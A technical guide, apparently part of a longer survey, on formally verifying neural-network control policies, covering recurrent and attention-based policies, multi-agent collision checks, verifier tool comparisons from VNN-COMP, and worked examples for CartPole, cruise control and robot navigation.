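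Two policies can agree in almost every state and still produce different outcomes, because the result depends on which states they disagree on. In one of Gross's taxi runs, the language model edited a network to match a list of optimal actions. The share of states with an optimal action rose from 37.9% to 98.4%, but the probability of meeting the fuel requirement fell from 1 to 0. One round of feedback from Storm repaired the network. Two other networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes didn't affect the outcome.

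The simplest solution is to deploy the tree. A team that wants to keep the network can instead check whether the two agree. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs and assigns one action to it, so a verifier can use an ordinary step-wise query to check that the network picks that action everywhere in the box. If every query succeeds, any proof about the tree also holds for the network. Some queries will probably fail, because the network's boundaries between actions are rarely parallel to the axes. Proving a closed-loop property would then require a model that allows either action in the boxes where the query failed.

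### Training a policy that is easy to verify

Tian and colleagues avoid the imitation problem by choosing a simple kind of policy before training. Their tool, LinCon, divides the state space into boxes, and a network outputs the coefficients of a linear rule for each box, such as a = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ for a state with two variables. Every state in a box gets the same coefficients, so after training the user can read off one rule per box and give the rules to a standard reachability tool. Tian and colleagues prove that the rules and the network produce identical runs, so a proof about the rules also holds for the trained policy, apart from rounding. A team with an existing policy would have to train a new one to use LinCon.

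LinCon verified all 26 test cases, while Polar verified 20 and Verisig 2.0 verified 9. In the most extreme case, LinCon took 3.29 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 seconds on one processor core, which is 438.6 times as long. The largest speedup over Polar is 47.7 times according to the paper's text, but the results include one of 54.8 times.

In these comparisons, LinCon verified the piecewise-linear policies, while the other tools verified ordinary networks trained for the same tasks. The speedups therefore show how much easier the piecewise-linear policies are to verify, but give little indication of how fast LinCon would be on an existing policy.

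The most impressive result is for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, where LinCon covered 15 steps in 1,054 seconds and the other tools covered two before a two-hour limit. But some of the new policies are very simple. The quadrotor policy reached the required reward with a single box, so it is one linear controller with three outputs and 39 coefficients. CartPole needed 16 boxes.

If a linear controller earns the same reward, a team has little reason to deploy a network that nobody can verify. Training took slightly longer than for an ordinary network (871 seconds instead of 782 for the quadrotor), and the rewards were comparable. The approach is less promising for tasks with camera images, because splitting the range of each of a thousand pixels in two would already create 2¹⁰⁰⁰ boxes.

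### A network that imitates the physics

In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, a stability proof applies only to the small ReLU network that approximates the quadrotor's motion. Kaulen and colleagues list the benchmark's networks at 275 parameters, and the benchmark's description gives no limit on the approximation error.

With such a limit, part of the proof could still hold for the true equations. In the earlier system, x halves at every step. If the true next state can differ from 0.5x by up to 0.01, the Lyapunov function V(x) = |x| has a next value of at most 0.5|x| + 0.01. This bound is smaller than |x| only if |x| is above 0.02. The system therefore approaches a band of ±0.02 around the goal, but the proof can't show that it comes to rest at the goal.

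In general, if the error is at most δ and V changes by at most L per unit of distance, the verifier has to prove that V falls by more than Lδ at each step. This requires only a slightly stronger output condition, so it adds little difficulty except near the goal. Proving that the error is at most δ for every state in the region is harder. A verifier can do this if the true equations are known and it supports their functions, but it could then use the equations directly.

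### A network that imitates the camera

For a policy that acts on camera images, the user faces a more basic problem, because no equation gives the image a camera will record in a given state. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, an image generator feeds its output directly into the taxiing controller. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of one per pixel, and the user can state the requirement in terms of the aircraft's position.

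A proof applies to the real camera if, for each position and heading, the generator can produce every image the camera might record. Two numbers can hardly capture shadows, rain, worn paint and other aircraft. A team can test the generator by taking real photographs and searching for inputs that reproduce them. If even the closest match always differs slightly from the photograph, the proof must also allow for that difference in every pixel, so the verifier again has to handle the large number of inputs that the generator was meant to avoid.

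A counterexample needs checking too, since the generator may have produced an image that no camera would record. The team can look at the image or try to recreate the scene.

The cGAN benchmark is further removed from a real camera. Its generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A proof shows that the two networks are consistent, but both could be wrong about how far away a real vehicle is.

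*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, lists modelling unpredictable physical environments as one of the main obstacles to verifying autonomous systems. In one of its case studies, a robot arm that grasps space debris must meet 20 formal requirements. Some of these appeared to hold in simulation, but tests on a physical arm revealed hardware limitations that the simulation had missed.

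## Policies with memory, attention or several agents

A single sensor reading often omits information a policy needs, such as how fast an obstacle is approaching, so many policies keep a memory of earlier observations. Kaulen and colleagues report that three tools in VNN-COMP 2025 (α,β-CROWN, NNV and PyRAT) list support for recurrent networks. To verify a recurrent policy, the user also has to specify what its memory can contain.

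### The memory as an input

A recurrent policy computes its action from the current observation o and a hidden state h, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step. Verifiers usually check such networks for robustness. The user fixes a sequence of inputs and lets each one vary slightly, and the verifier checks whether these variations can make the final output unacceptable. Marzari and Marchesini object that this ignores the other histories that could have led the agent to the same situation.

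Marzari and colleagues instead fix the observation o and a set Y of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the requirement if its output f(h, o) is in Y for some h in H*, the set of *feasible* hidden states. A hidden state is feasible if some real history of interaction produces it.

Suppose a robot's policy has one memory unit, h, which stores the previous distance to a wall. The policy brakes unless the wall seems to be receding by more than 0.5 metres per step (o − h > 0.5, where o is the current distance). The robot only moves forwards, by at most 0.5 metres per step. If the wall is now 1 metre away, the previous distance was between 1 and 1.5 metres, so the policy brakes. But if the user lets h take any value the sensor can report, from 0 to 5 metres, the verifier can return a counterexample at h = 0.2, where the policy drives on. This is a false alarm, because the robot can't have been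 0.2 metres from the wall one step earlier.

Restricting h to between 1 and 1.5 removes the false alarm but can hide a real fault. Recurrent networks usually start with a memory of zero, so if the robot can start a run 1 metre from the wall, h = 0 is also possible there, and the policy drives at the wall in its first step. To choose the right set of h values, the user has to know how the robot moves and how runs begin, even though the requirement is about a single decision.

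### Unrolling the network

Unrolling avoids having to guess H*. It starts from the known initial memory, uses one copy of the network per step, and passes the memory from each copy to the next. *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) explains that this gives a feed-forward network that is exactly equivalent to the original over the chosen number of steps. With n memory units and t steps, unrolling adds (t − 1)·n nodes. Every hidden state in the unrolled network comes from some sequence of inputs, but unless the query also includes an environment model, the environment may be unable to produce that sequence.

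*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checks whether a lander's tilt is below a limit after a given number of steps, and one of its tests uses a LunarLander policy with two recurrent layers of 32 units. With the strictest limit, an earlier unrolling tool took 23 seconds for one step and 8,649 seconds for five, and ran out of time at six. Encoding the memory directly as mixed-integer constraints made ten steps possible in 1,392 seconds. Using bound propagation first, to fix some ReLUs as active or inactive, reduced this to 396 seconds, but a landing usually takes hundreds of steps.

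### Bounding the memory with a box

Instead of keeping the exact constraints, a tool can store one interval per memory unit and update it at each step. This is much faster, but the intervals can grow even when the memory doesn't. Hosseini and colleagues give an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and one recurrent unit z, which starts at 0:

zₜ = max(0, max(0, x₂ − x₁) − max(0, x₁ + x₂) + zₜ₋₁)

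The term max(0, x₂ − x₁) is never larger than max(0, x₁ + x₂), so z always stays at 0. Interval bounds put the smaller term between 0 and 1 and the larger between 0 and 2, so they allow z to rise by 1 at every step and reach 3 after three steps. They therefore can't prove a requirement that z never exceeds 2 for the third step. A verifier that used the interval from 0 to 3 as the set of hidden states for the next decision would report a violation at z = 2.5, a value that never occurs.

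Jacoby and colleagues look for an invariant, a bound that holds at the start and is preserved by each step. Their toy network adds an input between −3 and 3 to its memory and applies a ReLU. Before step t, the memory is at most 3(t − 1). With this bound and an extra input for t, a single copy of the network is enough to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. But the bound is still an interval, so a counterexample may again rely on a memory value that can't occur.

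Invariants can also cover runs of unlimited length, although Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a policy meets a requirement over such runs. Using a piecewise-linear approximation of CartPole, they proved that a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 units keeps the pole's angle below π/40 (4.5 degrees) forever. For a policy with one layer of 32 units, the tool proved the same limit in 41 seconds but timed out on the looser limit of π/30, even though meeting the stricter limit guarantees meeting the looser one. Trying a stricter requirement may therefore help after a timeout.

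### Extracting a finite-state controller

Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, replace the recurrent network's continuous memory with a finite set of states. They insert a small layer of B neurons that each take the value −1, 0 or 1, so there are at most 3ᴮ memory states. They then run the modified network and record its transitions to build a finite-state controller, a table that gives the action probabilities and the next memory state for each combination of memory state and observation. The controller and a finite model of the environment together form a Markov chain that a model checker can analyse.

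A few memory states can be enough. In one example, the agent cannot tell three states apart and must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.9. A controller with one memory state that always goes up succeeds a third of the time. With two memory states, it can alternate between up and down and meet the requirement. In the largest experiment, with 160,000 environment states, a controller with nine memory states had a 0.98 probability of reaching its target without hitting an obstacle. The whole procedure, including ten rounds of retraining, took about two and a quarter hours.

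The guarantee covers the extracted controller, not the recurrent network. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes extraction as matching the network's decisions as closely as possible on sampled training runs, so the two may act differently elsewhere. As with an extracted decision tree, the simplest solution is to deploy the controller instead of the network. Marzari and colleagues rate this method Partial, which seems fair if the user wants to keep the network. Their table also lists it as step-wise, although it checks requirements on whole runs.

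### Estimating violations over feasible memories

Marzari and Marchesini's RNN-ProVe trains a classifier to recognize feasible hidden states, using pairs of environment states and hidden states recorded during the policy's training. It then draws random hidden states, discards those the classifier rejects, and measures how often the policy chooses an unsafe action in the rest.

The method was tested on robots that navigate a grid and see only the neighbouring cells. The baseline in the table uses the same classifier but computes the violation rate with linear bounds instead of sampling.

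| Grid | Memory units | Violations, all samples | Violations, accepted samples | Error margin (percentage points) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.87% | 1.42% | 1.0 | 1.43% in 216 s |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.24% | 13.37% | 1.05 | 13.01% in 1,051 s |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.94% | 0.79% | 2.61 | No result in 45 min |

On the smallest grid, about 99% of the violations among all samples came from hidden states that the classifier rejects. RNN-ProVe took less than a tenth of a second in every case. But on the largest grid the error margin is more than three times the estimate, so the result supports an upper bound of 3.4%, not one below 1%.

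The classifier is the weakest part of the guarantee. A run with finitely many discrete observations can produce only finitely many hidden states, and a random point almost never matches one exactly. But on the smallest grid the classifier accepted about one random point in eight, so it must be accepting points that are only close to feasible ones. It may also reject feasible states that training never reached, which could be the dangerous ones. For very small tasks, Marzari and Marchesini suggest enumerating the feasible histories directly, which avoids both problems.

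### When checking each agent is not enough

For a cooperative team, Marzari and colleagues count a violation if at least one agent has a feasible hidden state that leads it to an unsafe action, so the user can verify each agent separately. They write that this adds no conservatism, but leave open when separate verification is enough to guarantee the team's safety.

Two robots can collide even if each one's policy satisfies its safety requirement in every state. Suppose the robots face each other in a corridor with one empty cell between them, and each must never enter an occupied cell. Moving forward satisfies this requirement because the cell is empty, but if both robots move forward at the same moment, they enter the same cell and collide.

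A stricter rule, "never enter a cell next to another robot", would make the separate checks sufficient, but the robots would wait forever. It is more useful to give one robot right of way, so the eastbound robot may enter the cell and the westbound robot must wait. If the two robots' rules together provably prevent collisions, verifying each policy against its own rule is enough. Manganaris and colleagues discuss similar agreements, called assume-guarantee contracts, but report that nobody has yet applied them to learned policies at the scale practical robots need.

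The alternative is to put both policies in one query. Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett (2024), in *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies*, start with the relative positions that count as a collision and compute which positions could lead to them in one step. If all of those positions are already collisions, two robots that start apart never collide.

Forward analysis is less effective with several agents. One robot can pass another on the left or the right, and any convex set that contains both paths also contains the robot between them.

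A team of robots is collision-free if every pair is, so verifying ten robots takes 45 pairwise checks, which can run in parallel. Each check took 200 to 320 seconds for policies with two layers of 20 neurons. The method requires known linear dynamics and piecewise-linear activations such as ReLU, and the experiments used policies trained by imitation.

Some team requirements can be split exactly into one requirement per agent. In one of Marzari and Marchesini's tasks, two agents must both choose "push" when they stand in front of a box, so the team fails whenever either agent fails. However, they report only the worse agent's violation rate, 1.73% on the larger grid. If the agents fail in different situations, the team's rate could be up to twice as high, or up to ten times as high with ten agents.

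### Why attention loosens the bounds

A Transformer policy usually reads a window of past observations instead of a hidden state, so the verification query includes the history explicitly. But the query can still cover infeasible histories, because a box around ten past observations also contains sequences that no environment would produce.

Attention also makes the bounds looser. For each item in the window, the network scores it against the other items, turns the scores into weights with softmax, and uses those weights to average a set of values. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes a self-attention layer as mainly two matrix multiplications and a softmax. Both factors in these multiplications depend on the input, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights.

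If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, the tightest linear bounds on their product allow any value from −1 to 1 at x = y = 0, where the product is 0. Halving both ranges reduces this gap to a quarter of its size, but as with tanh, no number of splits eliminates it.

Softmax weights always add up to 1, but bounding each weight separately loses this constraint. Suppose two items each have a value of 1 and a score between −1 and 1. Their weighted average is exactly 1. Each weight alone can be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.88, so interval bounds put the average between 0.24 and 1.76.

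*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes the exact extremes of attention's weighted average when each score has its own interval. The maximum occurs when the items with the largest values have their highest possible scores and the rest have their lowest. The method therefore sorts the items by value and tries each cut-off. For 16 items, it checks 17 candidates instead of 65,536 combinations of extreme scores.

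It has been proved that no sound method can do better using the score intervals alone. Further improvement has to use the connections between scores, or between scores and values. For example, if two scores are always equal, both weights are exactly 0.5, but the intervals don't show this.

### The size of the networks

The Vision Transformer benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 has two image classifiers, one with two layers and one with three. Each has three attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention calculation. The networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, divide a 32 × 32 image into 4 or 16 patches, and classify about 60% of unmodified images correctly. The property to verify is that the class stays the same when every pixel value changes by up to 1/255.

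The designers made the networks shallow and narrow because Transformers are hard to verify. They also replaced the standard layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is linear after training because it scales values by fixed numbers. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the current values, which depends on the input. A team whose policy uses layer normalisation would have to train a new policy to make the same change.

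Some other networks in the competition contain Vision Transformers and are larger, but they have only four or five inputs.

Many control policies are smaller than these classifiers. The default PPO network in Stable Baselines3, for example, has a few thousand weights on a task such as CartPole. But developers now also use reinforcement learning to train far larger models. DeepSeek-R1, a 2025 language model, has 671 billion parameters, almost nine million times as many as the larger benchmark network. OpenVLA, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions, has about 7 billion, roughly 90,000 times as many. It originally learned by imitation, but *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robot policies, cites a framework for training such vision-language-action models with reinforcement learning.

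### What could be proved about a very large policy

Even with a much faster verifier, useful properties for these models would be hard to write. A user could require that a robot's next movement barely changes when each pixel changes slightly, or when a word in the instruction is replaced with a synonym from a list. Such a property covers only one image and one instruction. "Never knock over a cup" would need a description of every image that shows a cup within reach, and nobody can write that as limits on pixels.

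Limits on the output, such as a maximum speed for each joint, are easy to write. But a few lines of code after the network can clip the speed, so the limit holds whatever the network computes.

For a language model that issues commands, a rule such as "never delete a file" applies to the whole text it generates. The model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A proof would therefore have to cover many passes through the network, as in unrolling.

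In papers on robot models, "verifier" often means a second learned model that scores proposed actions before the robot executes one. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is a recent example. Such a check may prevent many mistakes, but it isn't a proof, and the second model can be wrong too.

Model checking can give exact results for a large model in a small environment, because it only has to run the policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* describes each state in a written prompt and reads the action from the model's answer. The random seed must be fixed so that the same prompt always gives the same answer. On grid worlds, the openly available models tested generally performed worse than ordinary reinforcement-learning policies.

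At one second per answer, 40,000 states would take about 11 hours. The method can't handle an agent that keeps its conversation history, because the agent gets a different prompt for every history. With four possible observations per step, there are more than a million histories after ten steps.

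## Choosing a tool for a given policy

A team with a particular policy needs to find out, ideally within a day or two, whether any tool can answer its question about that policy, and what would have to change first. The six questions below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, so the team can rule out an unsuitable tool early.

### Six questions to ask in order

1. Does the exported file reproduce the deployed policy's actions? Replay recorded observations through the file and compare its actions with those the running system executed.
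2. Does the tool support every operator in the file? Load the file and ask for something trivial, such as a proof that no output exceeds a million.
3. Can the property be written without changing its meaning? Write down the input set and the inequalities that describe a failure, and test them on an input with a known answer.
4. Does the property concern one decision or a whole run? A run also needs an environment model, and most network verifiers don't take one.
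5. What kind of answer is needed: a proof, a counterexample, a probability bound or a map of unsafe states?
6. Does a trial set finish in time?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the user can often make a change and ask that question again. They should record whether the change was exact, came with an error bound, or produced a different policy. A user whose requirement concerns a whole run can start with question 4, since it eliminates the most tools.

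For question 1, the recordings have to include extreme readings and actions. If the motor limit clips one action in a thousand, a replay of 100 random observations has a 90% chance of failing to show that the exporter left out the clipping step.

For question 2, an unsupported activation function doesn't always rule a tool out. Some tools accept sigmoid but not tanh, and tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. The user can double the weights and bias that produce z, replace the tanh with a sigmoid, and adjust the next layer from w·tanh(z) + b to 2w·σ(2z) + (b − w). This rewrite is exact apart from rounding, so the user can keep the policy and needs no error bound.

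Question 5 affects how powerful a tool the team needs. Marzari and colleagues recommend satisfiability solvers for finding counterexamples, but much simpler methods find most of them. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 competition, follows the network's gradient towards a violation and then tries bound propagation without any splitting. Ladner and colleagues report that, in the regular track, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982. On cersyve, the benchmark of safety certificates for control policies, it found all six violations but proved none of the six true properties. A team that only wants to debug its policy can start with a tool like this.

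### Running the trial

A trial set should contain ordinary states, states where the policy is close to switching actions, and at least one query with a known violation. Suppose a team wants to check 1,000 states and tries 50 of them with a two-minute limit on each. The tool settles 45 in three seconds each and times out on the other five. At that rate, the full set will take about four hours and leave about 100 states undecided, with more than 80% of the time spent on queries that time out. A 20-second limit would have given the same answers in the trial and would cut the full run to about 1.3 hours.

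Start-up time also adds up when a user launches a tool separately for each state. On the competition's machines, nnenum took 0.9 seconds to start, α,β-CROWN 5.6 and PyRAT 7.5. The organisers subtract this from the reported times, but launching PyRAT for 1,000 states would add about two hours. Putting many boxes in one file avoids the repeated launches, although the tool then gives a single verdict for all of them.

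The trial should start with the tool's default settings. Competition teams adapt their settings to the benchmarks. König instead ran the tools as a newcomer would, and notes that most have dozens of settings. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. König also found that the leading verifiers often solve different problems, so a second tool may solve some of the queries that the first could not.

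Two resources make a trial easier to set up. The VNN-COMP website links to notebooks from a January 2026 workshop, including one on creating the network and property files. The organisers have also published their evaluation platform, which runs on an ordinary server. A team could add its own policy as a private benchmark and run several competition entries on that benchmark.

### What the main tools accept

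The entries for six of the eight verifiers in the table come mainly from the developers' descriptions and the results in the 2026 competition report. Marabou and ModelVerification.jl were not in the 2025 or 2026 results, so their entries come from König and the survey by Marzari and colleagues. "Check release" means the user should consult the documentation for the version they install.

| Tool | Input formats | Networks | Closed loops | Complete for ReLU | Hardware | Extra licence |
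|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | ONNX, VNN-LIB 2.0 | General graphs, including tanh, recurrent networks and Transformers | No | Yes, with full splitting | CPU or GPU | Gurobi for some tasks |
| NeuralSAT | ONNX, VNN-LIB | ReLU and convolutional; has also solved sigmoid and Transformer tasks | No | Yes | GPU | Gurobi |
| PyRAT | ONNX, VNN-LIB 2.0 | ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, recurrent networks, Transformers | No | Yes | CPU or GPU | CEA licence, free for academic research |
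| Marabou | ONNX, VNN-LIB | ReLU, sigmoid, max pooling | No | Yes | CPU | Check release |
| nnenum | ONNX, VNN-LIB | ReLU | No | Yes | CPU | None; Gurobi optional |
| NNV | ONNX, VNN-LIB 2.0 | Fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | Yes | In exact mode | CPU; GPU only for its probabilistic mode | MATLAB |
| CORA | ONNX, VNN-LIB 2.0 | ReLU, sigmoid, tanh | Yes | Not claimed | GPU in the competition | MATLAB |
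| ModelVerification.jl | Check release | Fully connected, convolutional | No | Yes, with full splitting | Check release | Check release |

Gurobi is a commercial optimisation solver, and MATLAB is commercial numerical computing software. MATLAB users can also run α,β-CROWN through an interface introduced in release R2026a. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* demonstrates this interface on ONNX and VNN-LIB files.

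"VNN-LIB 2.0" marks the tools that solved competition tasks available only in that version. A "No" for closed loops means the user has to build the environment into the network file, for example by chaining copies of the policy.

Tables like this go out of date quickly. The survey lists NeuralSAT for fully connected networks only, but in 2026 it solved 137 of 200 tasks on large convolutional image classifiers. The survey also lists nnenum and PyRAT as sound without mentioning completeness, although their developers describe both as complete for ReLU networks.

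### What the competition scores say about policies

In the 2025 competition, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN scored 1,566.9 out of 1,600, ahead of NeuralSAT (1,430.2) and PyRAT (1,228.4). The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 in July 2026, so the maximum score rose to 2,400. α,β-CROWN won again, followed closely by the newcomer Vibecheck.

The total score is a poor guide to choosing a tool for a policy. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so cersyve's 12 tasks count as much as the 1,080 sentence-classification tasks. NeuralSAT solved 89% of those sentence tasks but scored zero on them because the organisers marked another 86 of its results as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. It would otherwise have finished third overall. It had no such penalties on ACAS Xu or cersyve.

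The benchmarks closest to policies are more informative. The table gives the 2026 total and how many tasks each tool solved, out of the number in brackets. A dash means the tool solved none or did not enter.

| Tool | Total score | ACAS Xu (186) | cersyve (12) | LSNC-ReLU (80) | NN4Sys (194) | Cruise control (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 186 | 12 | 80 | 194 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 186 | 12 | 80 | 184 | 49 |
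| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 186 | 11 | 8 | 163 | 49 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 183 | 12 | – | 121 | – |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 177 | 5 | 9 | 31 | 19 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 184 | 11 | – | – | – |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 183 | 3 | – | 22 | – |

For a few queries about a small ReLU policy, a licence the team already has may matter more than the tools' ranking. nnenum scored only about a fifth of the winner's total but solved 98% of the ACAS Xu tasks. On the first 45 of these tasks, where every property holds, PyRAT took 1 to 3 seconds per task, NeuralSAT took 11 to 31, and nnenum took 1 to 78.

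The tools differ much more on LSNC-ReLU, the stability benchmark for a quadrotor. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 tasks, while PyRAT and NNV found some violations but proved no properties. The time limit averaged less than half a minute per task, so PyRAT and NNV might do better with an hour. The α,β-CROWN team designed this benchmark and six others in the regular track, which may have given its tool an advantage, but Vibecheck comes from another university.

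In the cruise-control results, α,β-CROWN proved 34 properties and refuted the other 16, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each refuted 17, so at least one property has both a proof and a counterexample. None of the three tools lost points. The rules allow this when the counterexample meets the output condition only to within 0.0001. A team can guard against such borderline cases by proving a slightly stricter property than the one it needs.

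### How far the results carry over to trained policies

The 2022 competition had a benchmark dedicated to reinforcement learning, with policies for CartPole, LunarLander and Dubin's rejoin, but the 2025 and 2026 competitions had none. Marzari and colleagues compare runtimes on the same three tasks and ACAS Xu, using properties that concern sensor noise.

Marzari and colleagues plot the number of properties each tool settled against the total time it took. Many tools performed similarly on an ACAS Xu property, but on the other policies the bound-propagation tools outperformed the exact solvers as the number of properties grew. The paper singles out α,β-CROWN and ModelVerification.jl for scaling well, so these two are good first choices for checking thousands of states of a small policy.

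Every policy in the comparison is a fully connected ReLU network with discrete actions, so the results don't show how the tools would handle tanh activations, continuous actions, policies with memory, or properties of a whole run. Curves of this kind also don't show which properties each tool settled, so two tools that each settled 100 may have settled different ones.

The more recent benchmarks do contain some learned policies, though the benchmarks' names don't show it. Five of the eleven networks in NN4Sys choose the quality of a video stream as the connection changes, a task that *NN4SysBench* lists under reinforcement learning. The α,β-CROWN team clearly leads on NN4Sys, but it helped design the benchmark, and the totals also include database networks trained by supervised learning.

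ACAS Xu is a popular benchmark but an imperfect stand-in for an RL policy, because its networks were trained to imitate a lookup table. They resemble a small value network in size and in what their outputs mean, so a tool that can't load them will probably fail on a similar policy too. But the training method can greatly change the verification time, as the two navigation policies in ARCH-COMP showed. A 300-ReLU policy trained by reinforcement learning could therefore be much harder or much easier to verify than the ACAS Xu networks.

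### A ReLU policy for CartPole with noisy sensors

Suppose a deep Q-network balances a pole on a cart, and a team wants to know whether small sensor errors can change the network's choice of action. The network has two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs each. Its four inputs are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and it outputs a score for each of two actions.

For question 1, the user cuts the file just before the choice of action, adds any normalisation, and confirms that the deployed code no longer explores at random. The file then contains only multiplications, additions and ReLUs, which all eight tools support. If pushing right is the correct action, the policy fails when the left score is at least as high as the right one, so the output condition is a single inequality. Because the property concerns one decision, an ordinary proof or counterexample answers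 the question.

Choosing which states to test is difficult because every policy that uses both actions has a boundary where their scores are equal, and near it even small noise can change the action. Suppose the policy pushes right whenever the angle plus half the angular velocity is positive, and each reading can be wrong by 0.01. The errors can shift the sum by up to 0.015, so every state where the sum is within 0.015 of zero fails the test. Many of these failures are harmless, because the pole is nearly balanced and the policy chooses again 0.02 seconds later.

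A more useful query covers states where the wrong push matters, such as all those where the pole leans 0.1 to 0.2 radians to the right and is still falling. This also replaces many small boxes with one larger box, which may take longer to verify.

All eight tools pass the first five questions. A team with a GPU should start with α,β-CROWN, and one without a GPU or a Gurobi licence can try nnenum. The competition results on ACAS Xu suggest that the trial will finish quickly, since this policy has fewer than half as many ReLUs as an ACAS Xu network. The changes are all exact, so the policy is RL-ready for this property.

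### A tanh policy that controls a car for five seconds

Suppose a team has used PPO to train a cruise controller with the default tanh layers. The controller outputs an acceleration ten times a second, and the team wants to prove that the car keeps a safe gap for five seconds after the car ahead brakes.

The exported file lacks the normalisation and the clipping of the action. In a closed loop, a missing clip can produce a false proof instead of a false alarm. If the network outputs a braking command of 12 metres per second squared and the car can manage only 5, the unclipped model brakes harder than the car can. With a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the gap shrinks by 37.5 metres before the speeds match in the model, but by 90 metres on the road. The user therefore has to add the clip, and the tool has to support both tanh and the two ReLUs that represent the clip.

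If the safe gap is a fixed distance plus a multiple of the car's speed, the requirement is linear in the state and easy to write. But it covers fifty consecutive decisions, so only CORA and NNV remain from the table. CORA accepted a tanh policy in ARCH-COMP's spacecraft-docking task, although it returned "unknown". NNV also handles closed loops and took part in the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, which are not in the table, are also worth trying.

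The user must give each of these tools the equations of motion. JuliaReach's *Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC)* uses three for each car. The derivative of position is the speed v, the derivative of speed is the acceleration γ, and γ′ = −2γ + 2a − 0.0001v², where a is the commanded acceleration. The car therefore responds gradually to a command. Ignoring the small last term, it reaches about 63% of a newly commanded acceleration after half a second.

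The team can start the trial with a small range of initial states and a one-second run, and record the width of the computed range of gaps at the end of each second. If the width doubles every second, an initial uncertainty of 1 metre grows to 32 metres after five seconds, and there is little point in waiting for the full run.

If the team has a proven braking rule, it can check the policy against that rule instead. The rule in the lorry example is to brake fully whenever v² exceeds 10(p − v), where p is the gap and v is now the closing speed. The team can pass p and v through to the end of the network and compute v² − 10(p − v) as an extra output. A violation is then an input where this output is positive but the policy does not brake fully. α,β-CROWN supports tanh and has solved tasks that contain squares, so it could check the rule one decision at a time. But the rule assumes that the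 lorry keeps its speed and that the brakes act at once, so the team would first have to prove a stricter rule for this car.

The changes to the network are exact, but the policy is RL-ready for this requirement only if the team already has equations of motion it trusts.

### A recurrent policy that navigates

Suppose a team wants to prove that a robot never drives forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. The robot's policy reads laser distances and keeps a memory of 64 numbers.

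The file for a recurrent policy needs the memory as an extra input and an extra output. For question 1, the user has to replay whole runs, because small errors in the memory can build up and a missing reset affects the results only once a new run starts. Of the tools in the table, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NNV list support for recurrent networks. Another tool may accept a single step if it supports all the operators, because a step is a feed-forward graph when the memory is an ordinary input. Common recurrent designs multiply one computed value by another, which rules out tools restricted to ReLU layers.

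The property is harder to write for a policy with memory, because the user has to specify which memory values are possible. For some networks, the design itself gives a range that contains every possible value, though it may also include values that never occur. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, updates each memory value h to zh + (1 − z)n, where z lies between 0 and 1 and n is the output of a tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1. The new value always lies between h and n, so a memory that starts at zero stays between −1 and 1, whatever the robot has experienced.

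The user can give the verifier this whole range for all 64 values. If it returns "proved", the result holds for every possible history in the situations that X covers, and the team needs no environment model. This is worth trying for an hour, although with so many free inputs the most likely results are "unknown" or a counterexample with memory values that could never occur. Narrowing the range to the values seen in recorded runs makes a proof more likely, but the proof may not cover memory values that the robot reaches later.

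Long short-term memory (LSTM), the other common design, is less convenient because part of its memory can grow by up to 1 at each step. After 200 steps, the safe range is −200 to 200.

If the proof over the full range fails, the team can unroll the network for a short run or accept an estimate from RNN-ProVe. Neither option proves the original requirement for a robot that drives all day, so this policy is RL-ready only if the full-range proof succeeds.

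For a team that can retrain, a ReLU policy that reads the last four observations directly is simpler. All eight tools could load it, and the user could set limits in metres on each past reading. The robot might navigate worse with such a short history, so the team would have to measure its performance again before deploying it.
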